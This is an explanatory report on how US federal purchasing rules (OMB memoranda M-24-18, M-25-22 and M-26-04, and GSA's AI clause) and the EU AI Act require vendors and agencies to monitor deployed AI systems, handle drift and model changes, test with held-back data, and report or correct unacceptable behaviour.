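# Requiring vendors to monitor deployed AI systems and correct unacceptable behaviour

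## What agencies ask of vendors after an AI system goes into use

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, a memorandum to United States federal agencies known as M-25-22. Section 4(d) encourages agencies to have vendors "regularly monitor an AI system's performance and rectify behavior defined as unacceptable". It also encourages them to have vendors meet performance standards before deploying a new version, or return to the previous version if the new one fails those standards, and to use payment terms to reward satisfactory performance. The vendor here is the firm that holds the contract with the agency, whether or not it built the underlying model.

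An agency could write any of these five requests into a contract without the others. Regular monitoring means that the vendor repeatedly measures the system's behaviour while people use it, for example by comparing this month's share of wrong answers with last month's. Monitoring alone produces only a report. Correction is any step that stops the bad behaviour, from filtering the system's output to withdrawing the whole system. The vendor must correct only behaviour "defined as unacceptable", and since OMB supplies no definition, the contract has to name that behaviour in advance. Otherwise the agency and vendor will argue over whether a bad answer was a fault after the damage is done.

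The definition of unacceptable behaviour generally needs a number as well. A system that drafts ten thousand replies a month will get some wrong, so no vendor can meet a contract that forbids every error. The parties therefore set a threshold, the measured rate or score at which behaviour counts as unacceptable. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement institute, drew on three workshops and 87 papers. Practitioners who took part asked for performance baselines and for a specified deviation from the baseline that would trigger a correction or a review.

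Requiring a new version to meet performance standards before deployment helps keep bad versions out of use. Rollback, the return to an earlier version of a model or system, replaces a bad version that was deployed anyway. OMB joins the two with "or", which suggests that one is enough, but an agency would do better with both. Tests before release miss faults that appear only at scale, and if an agency relies on rollback alone, the public will encounter faults that testing could have caught. Rollback also requires someone to keep the old version in working order. Elsewhere in the memorandum, OMB tells agencies to ensure that the components needed to operate and monitor a system stay available for as long as necessary. That nearly covers this requirement, though it does not mention old model versions.

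For payment, OMB points agencies to the quality assurance surveillance plan (QASP), the US contract document that sets out what the agency will measure, how, how often and against what standard. Agencies can base bonuses and deductions on these measures, but OMB warns that they must consider whether the measures track the outcomes they care about. For example, a vendor whose bonus depends on the number of enquiries its chatbot closes has an incentive to close them whether or not they are resolved.

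### What the agency may ask for and what it must have

Federal agencies "are encouraged" to make all five requests, but none is required. In the preceding item of the same list, however, OMB writes that contract terms "must" give the agency itself the ability to regularly monitor and evaluate the system's performance, risks and effectiveness, for example every quarter or twice a year.

OMB requires an agency to use data that it has defined for any independent evaluation. The vendor should have no access to these data, and they should resemble as closely as possible the data the system handles in use. Test questions withheld in this way are called a held-back test set. A vendor that knew the questions could tune the system to them, and a good score would then show little about how the system handles other questions. The vendor must provide the access and time that the evaluation needs. OMB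 allows an agency to let the vendor run the tests where that is most appropriate, but the agency must then watch closely and require results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce them, if practicable.

Vendor monitoring is the vendor's regular measurement of how its system behaves in operation, and agency evaluation is the agency's testing of the deployed system with data the agency controls. A quarterly evaluation can reveal that a vendor has overstated how well its product works, but a fault that begins just after one test can continue for three months before the next. The vendor could check every day, and it may be the only party that knows when something has changed, but it has a commercial reason to find few problems. Rao and colleagues record that one participant in the NIST workshops asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when there are so many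 compliance failures. OMB requires the slower but more independent agency evaluation and leaves vendor monitoring, which could catch faults earlier, to negotiation.

Agencies do not always get the terms they want by negotiating. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) wanted generative AI to help communities write plans for natural hazards, and bought it through an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long. FEMA officials told the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that the existing terms did not let the agency require the vendor to carry out tests after the award (*Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, 2026).

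The gap matters most for high-impact AI, the federal term for AI whose output is a principal basis for agency decisions or actions that have legal force or significantly affect critical assets or people's rights, safety or access to services. A companion memorandum, M-25-21, requires agencies to monitor such systems continually, according to the law firm Covington's summary, *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0 Era Requirements* (2025), and M-25-22 requires them to write contracts that ensure compliance. An agency that rents a system it cannot inspect will struggle to monitor it without the vendor's measurements, so for high-impact AI the optional request is close to a practical necessity.

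M-25-22 repeats the definition in a footnote, but with "the primary basis" in place of the "a principal basis" that Covington and GAO both have. This wording is narrower because a decision can have several principal bases but hardly more than one primary basis. An agency following the footnote might therefore leave out a risk score that its staff weigh alongside other evidence.

### Why AI bought as a service needs more watching than other software

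GAO examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, covering 44 contracts and agreements, and found that most were for services. The agency typically pays for a licence, and the system runs on machines someone else controls. Plenty of ordinary software is supplied this way too, and its suppliers also update it remotely. But a payroll program follows a rule, so the same hours at the same rate should give the same pay before and after an update. If they don't, someone can find the line of code responsible. Nobody can tell from an AI model's code how it will answer a given question, and that answer can change in at least three ways.

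The developer may replace the model without the agency installing anything. For example, an agency's chatbot might warn people that renewing a permit takes six weeks, then omit the warning after the developer switches to a newer model that writes shorter answers. GAO notes that developers of commercial AI update their products continually, and participants in the NIST workshops listed the pace of vendors' releases among their obstacles. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared purchasing for the federal government, tests for such changes. For USAi, its platform of chat models for other agencies, it puts leading models through the same set of performance tests over time, partly to find out whether new versions justify prices that are often much higher. Advance notice would help an agency decide when to retest, but here too OMB uses mild language, saying that agencies "should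 consider", where relevant, requiring vendors to notify them before adding new AI features or components.

Rao and colleagues describe AI outputs as typically non-deterministic, which means that a system may behave differently given the same input. Even if the model has not changed, two applicants may ask the same question about a late form on the same afternoon, and one may be told that the office will accept it with an explanation while the other is told that it is too late. A single test therefore cannot prove that the system has got worse or that the vendor has fixed it. The agency and the vendor have to discuss error rates, which take many trials to measure.

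Drift is change over time in a system's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and right answers, that can lower its performance. The inputs change, for example, when a program that sorts letters learned its categories from last year's post and a flood this year brings thousands of letters about damaged homes. The program has rarely seen such letters and sends many of them to the wrong desk. The relation between inputs and right answers changes if the legislature moves a filing deadline from April to June, because people go on asking the same question but the old answer is now wrong. GAO uses "model drift" for the loss of reliability. It is more useful to keep the word for the cause, because a system can also lose reliability when a developer replaces the model, and rollback may undo a bad replacement but does not fix errors caused by drift.

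One FEMA tool was vulnerable to this problem. It used computer vision to assess structural damage from aerial images after disasters, and officials told GAO that they expected it to be less accurate on images from regions not in the training data. This was a prediction rather than a measured result, and FEMA has since retired the tool. The example still illustrates the difficulty, because a disaster agency cannot choose where its next images will come from. Drift is also hard to detect. No one decides to cause it, so no one sends a notice about it. Confirming it requires comparing the system's outputs with correct answers, which are often late, expensive or unavailable, according to research cited by Rao and colleagues.

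### Who can see and change what

The vendor is often not the developer, the firm that trained the model, and the developer may never deal with the agency. Federal agencies commonly get their models through resellers, or from software integrators and platform operators that build another firm's model into a larger product. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a later memorandum on political bias in large language models, explains that sellers closer to the developer can generally give the agency more information. It adds that when the seller is a third party, both the information and the possibility of direct changes to the product depend on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

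If a benefits chatbot starts giving a wrong deadline, the agency may see the answer itself or hear about it from an applicant who missed the date. The agency can warn its users, adjust the settings available to customers, or switch the chatbot off. The integrator that built the chatbot can check its own logs and change what surrounds the model. OMB lists the usual means as system prompts (standing instructions the model receives with every question), classifiers and filters that screen the output, and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). A firm that only resells access may be able to do little except pass the complaint along. If the developer does not share the model itself, only the developer can retrain it from scratch or decide how long the previous version remains available.

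The information needed to monitor a deployed system is divided in much the same way. Rao and colleagues, quoting earlier research, write that developers, hosts and providers have "only partial information" for monitoring. The developer knows what it changed in the model, but it learns how an agency uses the model only if someone downstream keeps track and shares the results. The agency usually has no idea what changed in the model, even when it knows which answers led to a wrongly refused claim.

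Agencies and vendors have to share records to monitor a system together, and those records are sensitive. A benefits chatbot's logs, for example, contain personal details that the law may forbid a firm to share without consent. The logs are also government data, a term that covers what the agency puts into the system and what the system produces for it. OMB wants vendors to collect and keep agency information only when the contract's purposes reasonably require it. It also wants contracts to bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public inputs and outputs unless the agency explicitly consents. An agency that asks a vendor to monitor a system therefore has to settle which records the vendor may read, or the vendor can use these restrictions as an excuse not to monitor.

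A vendor between the agency and the model's developer can safely promise only what its own agreement with the developer allows it to deliver. An integrator that promises rollback without any right to the old model may be unable to deliver it. The agency's contract is still with that integrator, and *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA's new AI clause keeps the prime contractor responsible whoever built the model. This gives the agency someone to hold to account, but it does not give the integrator access to the model. The agency is best placed to ask about that access before the award, while the vendor still wants the contract.

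### The kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence can help show whether these requirements work. Rules and contracts show what a vendor has promised and what an agency could enforce, but not whether the vendor keeps its promises or the agency enforces them. Statistical theory shows how many cases someone must check to detect a fault of a given size. Controlled tests, in which researchers plant known faults or put the same questions to different versions of a model, show what a monitor can catch when the right answer is known beforehand. Observation of systems in service shows how behaviour changes under real use, though the cause is usually less certain. Case reports show how a particular fault was found and what people did about it, but they over-represent failures that reached the news. Audits and surveys show how common a practice is among the agencies they cover, to the extent that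 the files are complete and the officials' answers accurate.

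## What US federal rules and contract clauses require

OMB was already encouraging vendor monitoring before it issued M-25-22. In September 2024, it wrote in M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), that agencies "should consider" contract terms requiring vendors to monitor performance regularly and "rectify any unwanted system behavior", for example by retraining the model. A performance result or a particular event would trigger the correction. Where practicable, the parties would agree before the award how often the vendor had to report, review and update.

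OMB rescinded M-24-18 in April 2025 and carried the request over into M-25-22 without the triggers, the examples or the timetable. It also changed "unwanted" to "defined as unacceptable", which is fairer to vendors because an agency can call almost anything unwanted after it has happened. Losing the triggers is a drawback, because a contract without one can require the vendor to correct bad behaviour but never establish when it has to start. A trigger could be based on performance, such as an error rate above 3% in any month, or on an event, such as the developer replacing the model. M-25-22 does not stop agencies from copying the old wording.

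In both memoranda, agencies have to follow provisions that say "must" but may decline those that say "should" or "encouraged". A provision binds a vendor only once the agency writes it into a contract.

### From M-24-18 to M-25-22

The testing and monitoring duties in Young's memo applied to AI that affects people's rights or safety. OMB's M-25-22 applies the corresponding contract terms to AI purchases in general, so they cover many more contracts, but the terms are less detailed. In both memos, the requirement for notice of new features covers AI purchases in general.

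| Contract term | M-24-18 (2024) | M-25-22 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor monitors the system and corrects it | Should consider | Encouraged |
| Agency can regularly monitor and evaluate the system | Must | Must |
| Vendor cannot see the agency's test data | Should, to the extent practicable | Should |
| Contract details the vendor's testing procedures | Must, including how often | Must |
| Vendor reports serious malfunctions | Must, to the greatest extent practicable | No such term |
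| Vendor gives notice of new AI features | Should require | Should consider requiring, where relevant |

The largest change is the omission of a term on malfunctions. Young wanted vendors to disclose serious AI incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one had occurred, or within a time suited to its severity. Each agency would decide what counted as serious. Her examples included harm to people's rights or safety, disruption of critical infrastructure and failure of the agency's mission. Without such a term, a vendor could discover that its system was rejecting valid claims, fix the fault and tell no one. The agency then wouldn't know that it had to reopen the affected claims.

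OMB only encourages agencies to require monitoring, but it says contracts "must detail the examination, testing, and validation procedures of the vendor". Agencies can use this rule to check whether a vendor tests its system after deployment, because the absence of such procedures would be obvious in the contract. The rule no longer mentions frequency, so the agency has to ask how often each test will run.

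Both memoranda require a vendor's tests for the agency to be reproducible only "if practicable". A vendor that has since retired the model it tested can honestly say that reproducing the test is not practicable. The agency can avoid this by requiring the vendor to save the questions, the answers and the model's version number from every test. Young also recognised that a vendor is sometimes best equipped to watch for declining performance, and required agencies to oversee any vendor that did so for them. M-25-22 has no equivalent passage about monitoring.

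Agencies are also less free to share test results than before. Under M-24-18, contracts could not stop an agency from disclosing how it tested a system or what it found. Under M-25-22, contracts may not stop agencies from "internally" disclosing the vendor's testing methods and results. A vendor could therefore try to negotiate a ban on warning other agencies about a fault in a product they also use. This is somewhat at odds with another part of M-25-22, in which OMB has GSA build a shared repository so that agencies can pass on what they learn about buying AI.

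Young gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to bring existing contracts for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into line. M-25-22 applies to contracts whose solicitations came out on or after 30 September 2025, 180 days after the memorandum, and to older contracts only when an agency exercises an option to renew or extend them after that date. A long contract already under way may therefore contain none of these terms.

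### Oversight, retirement and exclusions in M-25-22

Once a contract is running, agencies "must perform effective system oversight consistent with the terms of the contract". The contract therefore limits what an agency can oversee, and an agency that failed to secure access to a system's logs can oversee little. OMB says this oversight includes monitoring performance to identify emerging risks to privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Agencies should also, to the extent practicable, arrange periodic evaluations of whether the system is worth its cost and risk.

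Where practicable, agencies should set sunset criteria, which are conditions for ending the use of a system. OMB lists changes in cost, agency needs, the vendor's proposed requirements and model performance as possible signals. A sunset criterion resembles the threshold for correction, except that crossing it leads the agency to reconsider using the system at all. For example, an agency might decide before launch to retire a translation tool that fails three quarterly evaluations in a row. Agreeing on this is easier before staff have reorganised their work around the tool.

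The passage on new features contains only advice to consider asking vendors for notice. It begins "As required by Section 3(g)", but that section concerns the shared repository and doesn't require vendors to give notice. A replacement model probably counts as a new component, but a small adjustment to the existing model might not, even if it changes more answers than a replacement would.

The OMB memorandum does not apply to the intelligence agencies or to AI bought as a component of a national security system. It also excludes AI that a contractor chooses to use incidentally while doing other work, such as a chatbot that a consultant uses to tidy up a report.

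The exclusion for common commercial products is harder to apply. OMB tells agencies to ask whether the product is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial purposes apart from AI. An ordinary word processor that suggests text and corrects spelling would probably be exempt, but one that people use mainly for its AI functions would probably be covered. The answer can change after purchase. For example, an agency might buy an office suite for typing letters, and an update might then add a drafting assistant. Two years later, staff might rely on the assistant to explain why applications failed, although the purchasing office may never have recognised the suite as AI.

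### Monitoring high-impact AI

M-25-21, which OMB issued on the same day as M-25-22, puts stronger duties on agencies that use high-impact AI. They must test these systems and have people review them periodically, where feasible. Monitoring must be able to detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system after deployment, and changes in its context of use or its data. Agencies must act on the problems they find, and they must stop using a high-impact system that does not meet the minimum practices unless they grant a waiver.

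These duties belong to the agency, which applies them to the vendor through the contract terms that M-25-22 requires. When practicable, agencies must also disclose in the solicitation that they plan such a use or think one is reasonably likely. Vendors need to know this before they bid because monitoring a system that helps decide disability claims costs more than monitoring one that sorts meeting notes. OMB also says agencies should obtain enough information to complete an AI impact assessment, a written analysis of a system's likely effects and risks.

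An agency may not know that a hosted model has changed unless the vendor tells it. Agencies should therefore require notice of new components in high-impact AI, rather than merely consider requiring it.

### Documents and feedback for language models

OMB added requirements for large language models in December 2025 with M-26-04, its memorandum on truthfulness and political neutrality. Agencies must now request four things in every solicitation for such a model:

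- an acceptable use policy, which separates appropriate from inappropriate uses;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test scores;
- resources that help people use the product properly;
- a way for users to send the vendor feedback about outputs that violate OMB's principles.

Most of this describes the product at the time of sale. A model card might report a high score on a public test, but it won't show how the model performs in an agency's benefits chatbot six months later. OMB doesn't require agencies to ask for updated disclosures, but a footnote says they should consider doing so when a vendor adds AI features or components. Agencies that want more may also ask how the vendor continuously assesses the model through evaluations and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour.

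The feedback channel does operate after deployment, but OMB accepts one as simple as a general inbox. Separately, agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, which must include a process for their own users to report offending outputs. OMB does not require anyone to count the reports or answer them within a set time. Users also report only the problems they notice, and someone who asks a chatbot for a filing deadline usually doesn't know it, so they are unlikely to spot a wrong date. The memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

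An agency can require much more than this. On 8 May 2026 the Department of Energy issued an acquisition letter, *Implementation of OMB Memo M-26-04* (2026), with a clause that its contracting officers must put into applicable contracts. The clause requires the contractor to evaluate the system for bias and update those evaluations periodically. Every year, or as often as the department specifies, the contractor must verify again that the system complies. It must also sort and address users' reports of problems, and supply summaries on request.

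The Energy Department requires written notice before any material change that is reasonably likely to affect factuality, neutrality or safety, including a change to the model's architecture or safety policies. OMB only advises agencies to consider asking for notice. The Energy Department's accompanying letter also tells purchasing staff that solicitations should set minimum accuracy and performance thresholds, which give contractors a specific standard to monitor against.

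The clause is less clear about continuous monitoring. On request, the contractor must describe its "post-deployment monitoring programs used to detect bias, drift, or degradation in accuracy". This implies that such programmes exist, but no other sentence plainly requires the contractor to run a programme to detect drift. An annual check would satisfy the clause's default schedule but could leave a fault in place for most of a year.

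It is also unclear whether the contractor or the government writes the bias tests, since the clause refers to "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", which could mean either. If the contractor provides the questions, they cannot replace the agency's held-back test set. Pending further guidance, the letter also excludes the department's management and operating contracts, through which contractors run most of its national laboratories.

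### GSA's clause from draft to policy

GSA has tried to write such duties into a standard clause for its own contracts, 552.239-7001. It first circulated a draft in January 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). On 6 March it released a version, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), that covered AI systems generally. GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule, the set of standing contracts through which agencies buy commercial products and services. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reports that GSA then postponed the addition and extended the comment period to 3 April.

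The March draft included vendor monitoring. Contractors had to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that the system was "developed and monitored" according to principles of truthfulness and neutrality. They also had to improve how they detected faults, partly through "regular evaluation of system outputs (excluding Data Outputs) against verified factual sources". GSA defined data outputs as the content that the system generates in performing the contract, so a vendor could satisfy this sentence by asking a benefits chatbot its own questions about published rules and checking the replies, without looking at what the chatbot told real applicants. That would protect applicants' privacy, but it would miss faults that appear only in response to questions applicants ask.

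The March draft required the vendor to give notice within seven days of "identifying" a change that materially increased bias or weakened certain safety limits. The notice had to describe the change, its purpose, how the vendor had evaluated it and any new limitations. Because the deadline ran from identification, a vendor that did little measurement would have had little to report. The draft also did not clearly cover drift, since the duty concerned an "AI service change" and a system can drift while the vendor changes nothing.

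The vendor also had to make a "reasonable effort" to give the government access to a successor model before it replaced or discontinued the existing one. Both models had to be available for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. During that time an agency could put the same test questions to both, compare the error rates and adjust its instructions to the new model. GSA did not define the difference between major and minor versions, and it did not include a right to return to the old model after the switch. The parties to an individual order could agree to change these terms on notice and access, so either could ask for a different overlap, such as 90 days for an agency or none for a vendor.

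The terms on government testing were much stronger, and the parties could not revise them for individual orders. The government could run automated assessments at any time, with its own benchmarks, on the system "as deployed and configured for government users". Testing the configured system matters because an integrator's instructions and filters can make a good model give bad answers or hide a bad model's faults. The vendor had to supply the tools and interfaces for these assessments.

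GSA also classed the government's benchmarks as government data, which vendors could not use for training. This helps protect secret test questions, which an agency has to send to the vendor's machines to test a hosted model. The agency can withhold the answers, but after the first test only the contract prevents the vendor from studying the questions.

### The June draft and the final clause

GSA published a revised draft, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), on 17 June and took comments until 3 August. The revision narrowed the scope from AI in general to large language models that process government data. It also extended coverage from the Multiple Award Schedule to GSA's other contracts (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026).

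The June draft kept the provisions on change. The law firm Alston & Bird describes a seven-day notice, and another firm, PilieroMazza, describes access to successor models for 30 and 15 days under a standard of reasonable efforts. The March draft had the same periods and essentially the same standard, although PilieroMazza presents the duty as far lighter than before. *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government contractors, lists bias monitoring among the duties in the June draft. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected to "undisclosed, bespoke government standards" for evaluating models.

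GSA then issued the clause as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its standard purchasing regulation for a whole category of contracts before completing a formal rule. GSA updated the memorandum containing the clause on 28 September and set an effective date of 19 October, though contracting officers could use the clause immediately. Will's account of the final text mentions neither vendor monitoring nor access to successor models, so an agency should check the clause itself before relying on either.

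| Provision | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | Class deviation, effective 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor monitoring | Commercial efforts to monitor; regular evaluation that excludes outputs produced for the government | Bias monitoring | — |
| Notice of harmful changes | Within 7 days of identifying the change | Within 7 days | Within 7 days, including for worse performance or truthfulness |
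| Access to successor models before replacement | Reasonable effort; 30 days (major version) or 15 days (minor version) | Reasonable efforts; 30 or 15 days | — |
| Government's own automated tests | At any time, with its own benchmarks | Evaluation against government standards that vendors had not seen | Right to test for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors |

One sentence that Will quotes suggests that GSA has moved away from vendor monitoring. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" the model so that it answers factually. The March version used the words "developed and monitored". Another paragraph may still require monitoring, but this one concerns how the vendor builds and configures the model, which it could do well without monitoring the model afterwards.

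### What contractors objected to and what GSA changed

Contractors mainly complained that GSA had given duties to firms that could not carry them out. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement argued that most contractors integrate or use someone else's model, and that bias monitoring and audit logs depend on the model supplier's cooperation. The coalition asked GSA to protect contractors from liability when the supplier refuses to cooperate. The Business Software Alliance wanted the clause to apply only to the models' developers, arguing that a contractor cannot "flow up" the government's terms to them.

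Exempting integrators from monitoring requirements would go too far. An integrator may be unable to retrain a model, but it can still put a hundred fixed questions to its own product every night and compare the answers with last week's, without anyone's permission. A sensible clause would require this kind of monitoring while limiting the integrator's responsibility for changes that only the developer can make.

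GSA compromised. The prime contractor is still responsible for implementing the clause and must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. But the clause's duties now pass down to subcontractors that both handle government data and design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the language model processing it, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Nvidia's Bruce Andrews, quoted by Will, had argued in the summer that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". Tying duties to data is reasonable for monitoring, because the firm that hosts a model usually handles the data and controls which version is running, whereas a developer that only publishes a model for others to download can do neither.

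Wiley also explains that a contractor can demonstrate compliance by passing the terms down to subcontractors, collecting their attestations and documenting its checks on them. These steps only record promises and vetting, so a contractor could complete them all while its chatbot gave out the wrong deadline.

The Business Software Alliance asked the government to use widely available evaluation methods. Vendors can reasonably object to failing a test when nobody has explained the standard. However, using only published questions would conflict with OMB's advice to keep test data from the vendor. An agency could address both concerns by publishing what it measures, how it scores the answers and what score it requires, while keeping the questions secret. GSA kept its right to conduct automated assessments of bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", so vendors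 still cannot tell in advance everything the government might measure.

The notice requirement drew objections too. GovWin IQ reported that small firms could struggle with it, and the Association for Competitive Technology (2026) complained that the "material change" standard was absolute. GSA kept the seven-day period but clarified what a vendor must report. The March wording was unclear about whether a simple loss of accuracy required notice, because it mentioned performance and truthfulness only at the end of a phrase about safety limits. Will reports that the final clause covers any material change that materially "degrades performance or truthfulness of outputs".

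Seven days is still a long time for a busy service. A chatbot that handles 2,000 enquiries a day would handle 14,000 before the vendor had to report a harmful change. The Energy Department's advance notice is better when the vendor plans a change and can foresee that it will cause trouble. An agency also needs notice after the event, because the vendor won't foresee some harmful effects.

The final clause has a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but Wiley explains that this deadline applies to material violations of the clause, whereas in 2024 Young wanted reports of serious malfunctions. Since GSA asks for reasonable efforts at factual answers, a vendor can make those efforts and still produce a system that misinforms thousands of people without violating that term.

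GSA also changed the clause's scope, which now expressly includes AI-enabled document and productivity tools. The clause may therefore cover some office software that M-25-22 excludes as a common commercial product. It applies when a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying and government data goes into or comes out of it. It does not apply to tools that a contractor uses only internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise.

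### Where the clause stands

*‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that some of the earlier critics welcomed the result but still worried about how the clause would work in practice. The contractors' association PSC (2026) had asked GSA to phase the requirements in. GSA allowed three weeks between updating its memorandum and the effective date, and left changes to existing contracts to each contracting officer's discretion. Two agencies using the same chatbot under different contracts could therefore have different rights to be notified for some time.

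GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule on 6 November 2026, in an update called Refresh 34. It is unconfirmed whether this happened on schedule, so a buyer should check whether the contract it intends to use contains the clause. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come, but no date has been announced. Until then, the deviation remains GSA policy unless GSA rescinds it.

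## What other governments and product regulators require

US agencies can impose the duties described so far only through contracts, but the European Union has put similar duties into law. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires certain firms to monitor their systems after sale and correct them, even if the buyer did not ask for this. These duties apply to high-risk AI, which EU legislators define mainly by lists. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Annex III covers uses in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services.

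The Act divides responsibilities between a provider and a deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name, according to the definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The deployer is whoever uses the system, normally the agency. An integrator that sells a benefits-eligibility tool under its own brand is therefore the provider, even if another firm trained the tool's model.

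The definition of a provider explicitly includes public authorities. An agency that commissions a tool and runs it under its own name may have the provider's duties, and it would then need a contract to delegate the monitoring to the firm that built the tool.

### From monitoring to correction under the AI Act

The provider starts with a post-market monitoring plan, which is part of the system's technical documentation. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 72*, the provider must then "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, so waiting for complaints is not enough. The data can come from deployers or other sources, but the duty does not cover sensitive operational data held by police and other law-enforcement deployers. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

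Monitoring is meant to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, which include accuracy, human oversight and record-keeping. The Act sets no error rate or testing schedule, and requires only that monitoring be proportionate to the technology and its risks. However, providers must declare a system's accuracy in its instructions for use. If monitoring finds that an eligibility tool is 88% accurate, the tool falls short of its declared accuracy if the instructions promised 95%, but not if they promised 85%. An agency should therefore examine the declared figure closely before it buys.

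Under *Article 26*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, an agency that deploys a system must also monitor it according to the provider's instructions and, where relevant, pass information back to the provider. If the agency has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. The European Commission's summary of *Article 26* adds that deployers must keep logs for at least six months. An agency should probably keep them longer where the law permits, because someone wrongly refused a benefit may take more than six months to appeal, and the logs may be the only record of what the system did.

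A provider that considers, or has reason to consider, that its system does not conform to the Act must act immediately. The European Commission's text of *Article 20* lists four options: bring the system into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, whereas recall also takes the system away from deployers who already have it. Rolling back to a version that conformed would be one way to bring the system into conformity, although rollback is not on the list. The provider must tell its distributors and, where applicable, its deployers. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes, together with any deployer that reported the problem, and inform the authorities.

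The Act, rather than the agency's contract, sets out what a provider must correct. A provider could comply fully with the Act even if its tool sent applicants letters so confusing that their calls overwhelmed the agency's phone lines. The agency would need a contract term to require a fix.

### Reporting serious incidents

Some failures must also go to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of these harms:

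- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused it, or that a causal link is reasonably likely. The report is normally due within 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A provider that does not yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 73*.

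If an eligibility tool began refusing applicants because of a disability, EU rules would probably give the provider 15 days to report it to a regulator, which can act against the product in every office using it. GSA's clause gives vendors seven days to give notice of harmful changes, but they report to the government as a customer.

In September 2025 the Commission published draft guidance on some difficult points, including how to judge whether an AI system caused an incident and when a provider becomes "aware" of one. It had not issued the final version by late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The meaning of "aware" matters because the reporting deadline is counted from that moment, which favours providers that monitor little. GSA's March draft favoured them too.

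### Which duties apply now

In July 2026, a few days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the sections of the Act that contain Articles 20 and 26. EU legislators made the change because technical standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

| Duty | Who owes it | Start for Annex III uses | Start for Annex I products |
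|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, withdraw, disable or recall (Article 20) | Provider | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Monitor use and inform the provider (Article 26) | Deployer | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Monitor after sale (Article 72) | Provider | 2 August 2026 on paper, 2 December 2027 in effect | 2 August 2026 on paper, 2 August 2028 in effect |
| Report serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider | 2 August 2026 on paper, 2 December 2027 in effect | 2 August 2026 on paper, 2 August 2028 in effect |

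It is harder to tell when Articles 72 and 73 start to apply. They are in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 covers them. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives that date. But Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, writes in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* that incident reporting starts along with the other high-risk duties.

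The bank is right in practice, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not yet apply. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act will apply to high-risk systems put on the market before those rules start only if their design later changes significantly. This limit covers every high-risk system an agency can buy today. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also supports the bank's view, since it does not list incident reporting among the rules that authorities began enforcing in August 2026.

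Developers of general-purpose models that the EU classes as posing systemic risk must already report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. An agency may never hear of such a report, even if its own chatbot runs on the model.

### Systems bought before the rules start

Article 111(2) gives older systems a long grace period. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. An agency that buys an eligibility tool in December 2026 could therefore use it for more than three and a half years before the provider has any legal duty to monitor it.

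The exemption covers a type of system rather than each copy. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, a provider that has lawfully supplied one unit may keep supplying others of the same type and model, provided the design stays the same. A vendor that sells its first copy in November 2027 could therefore sell the same tool to other agencies in 2029 and not have to meet the high-risk rules until August 2030.

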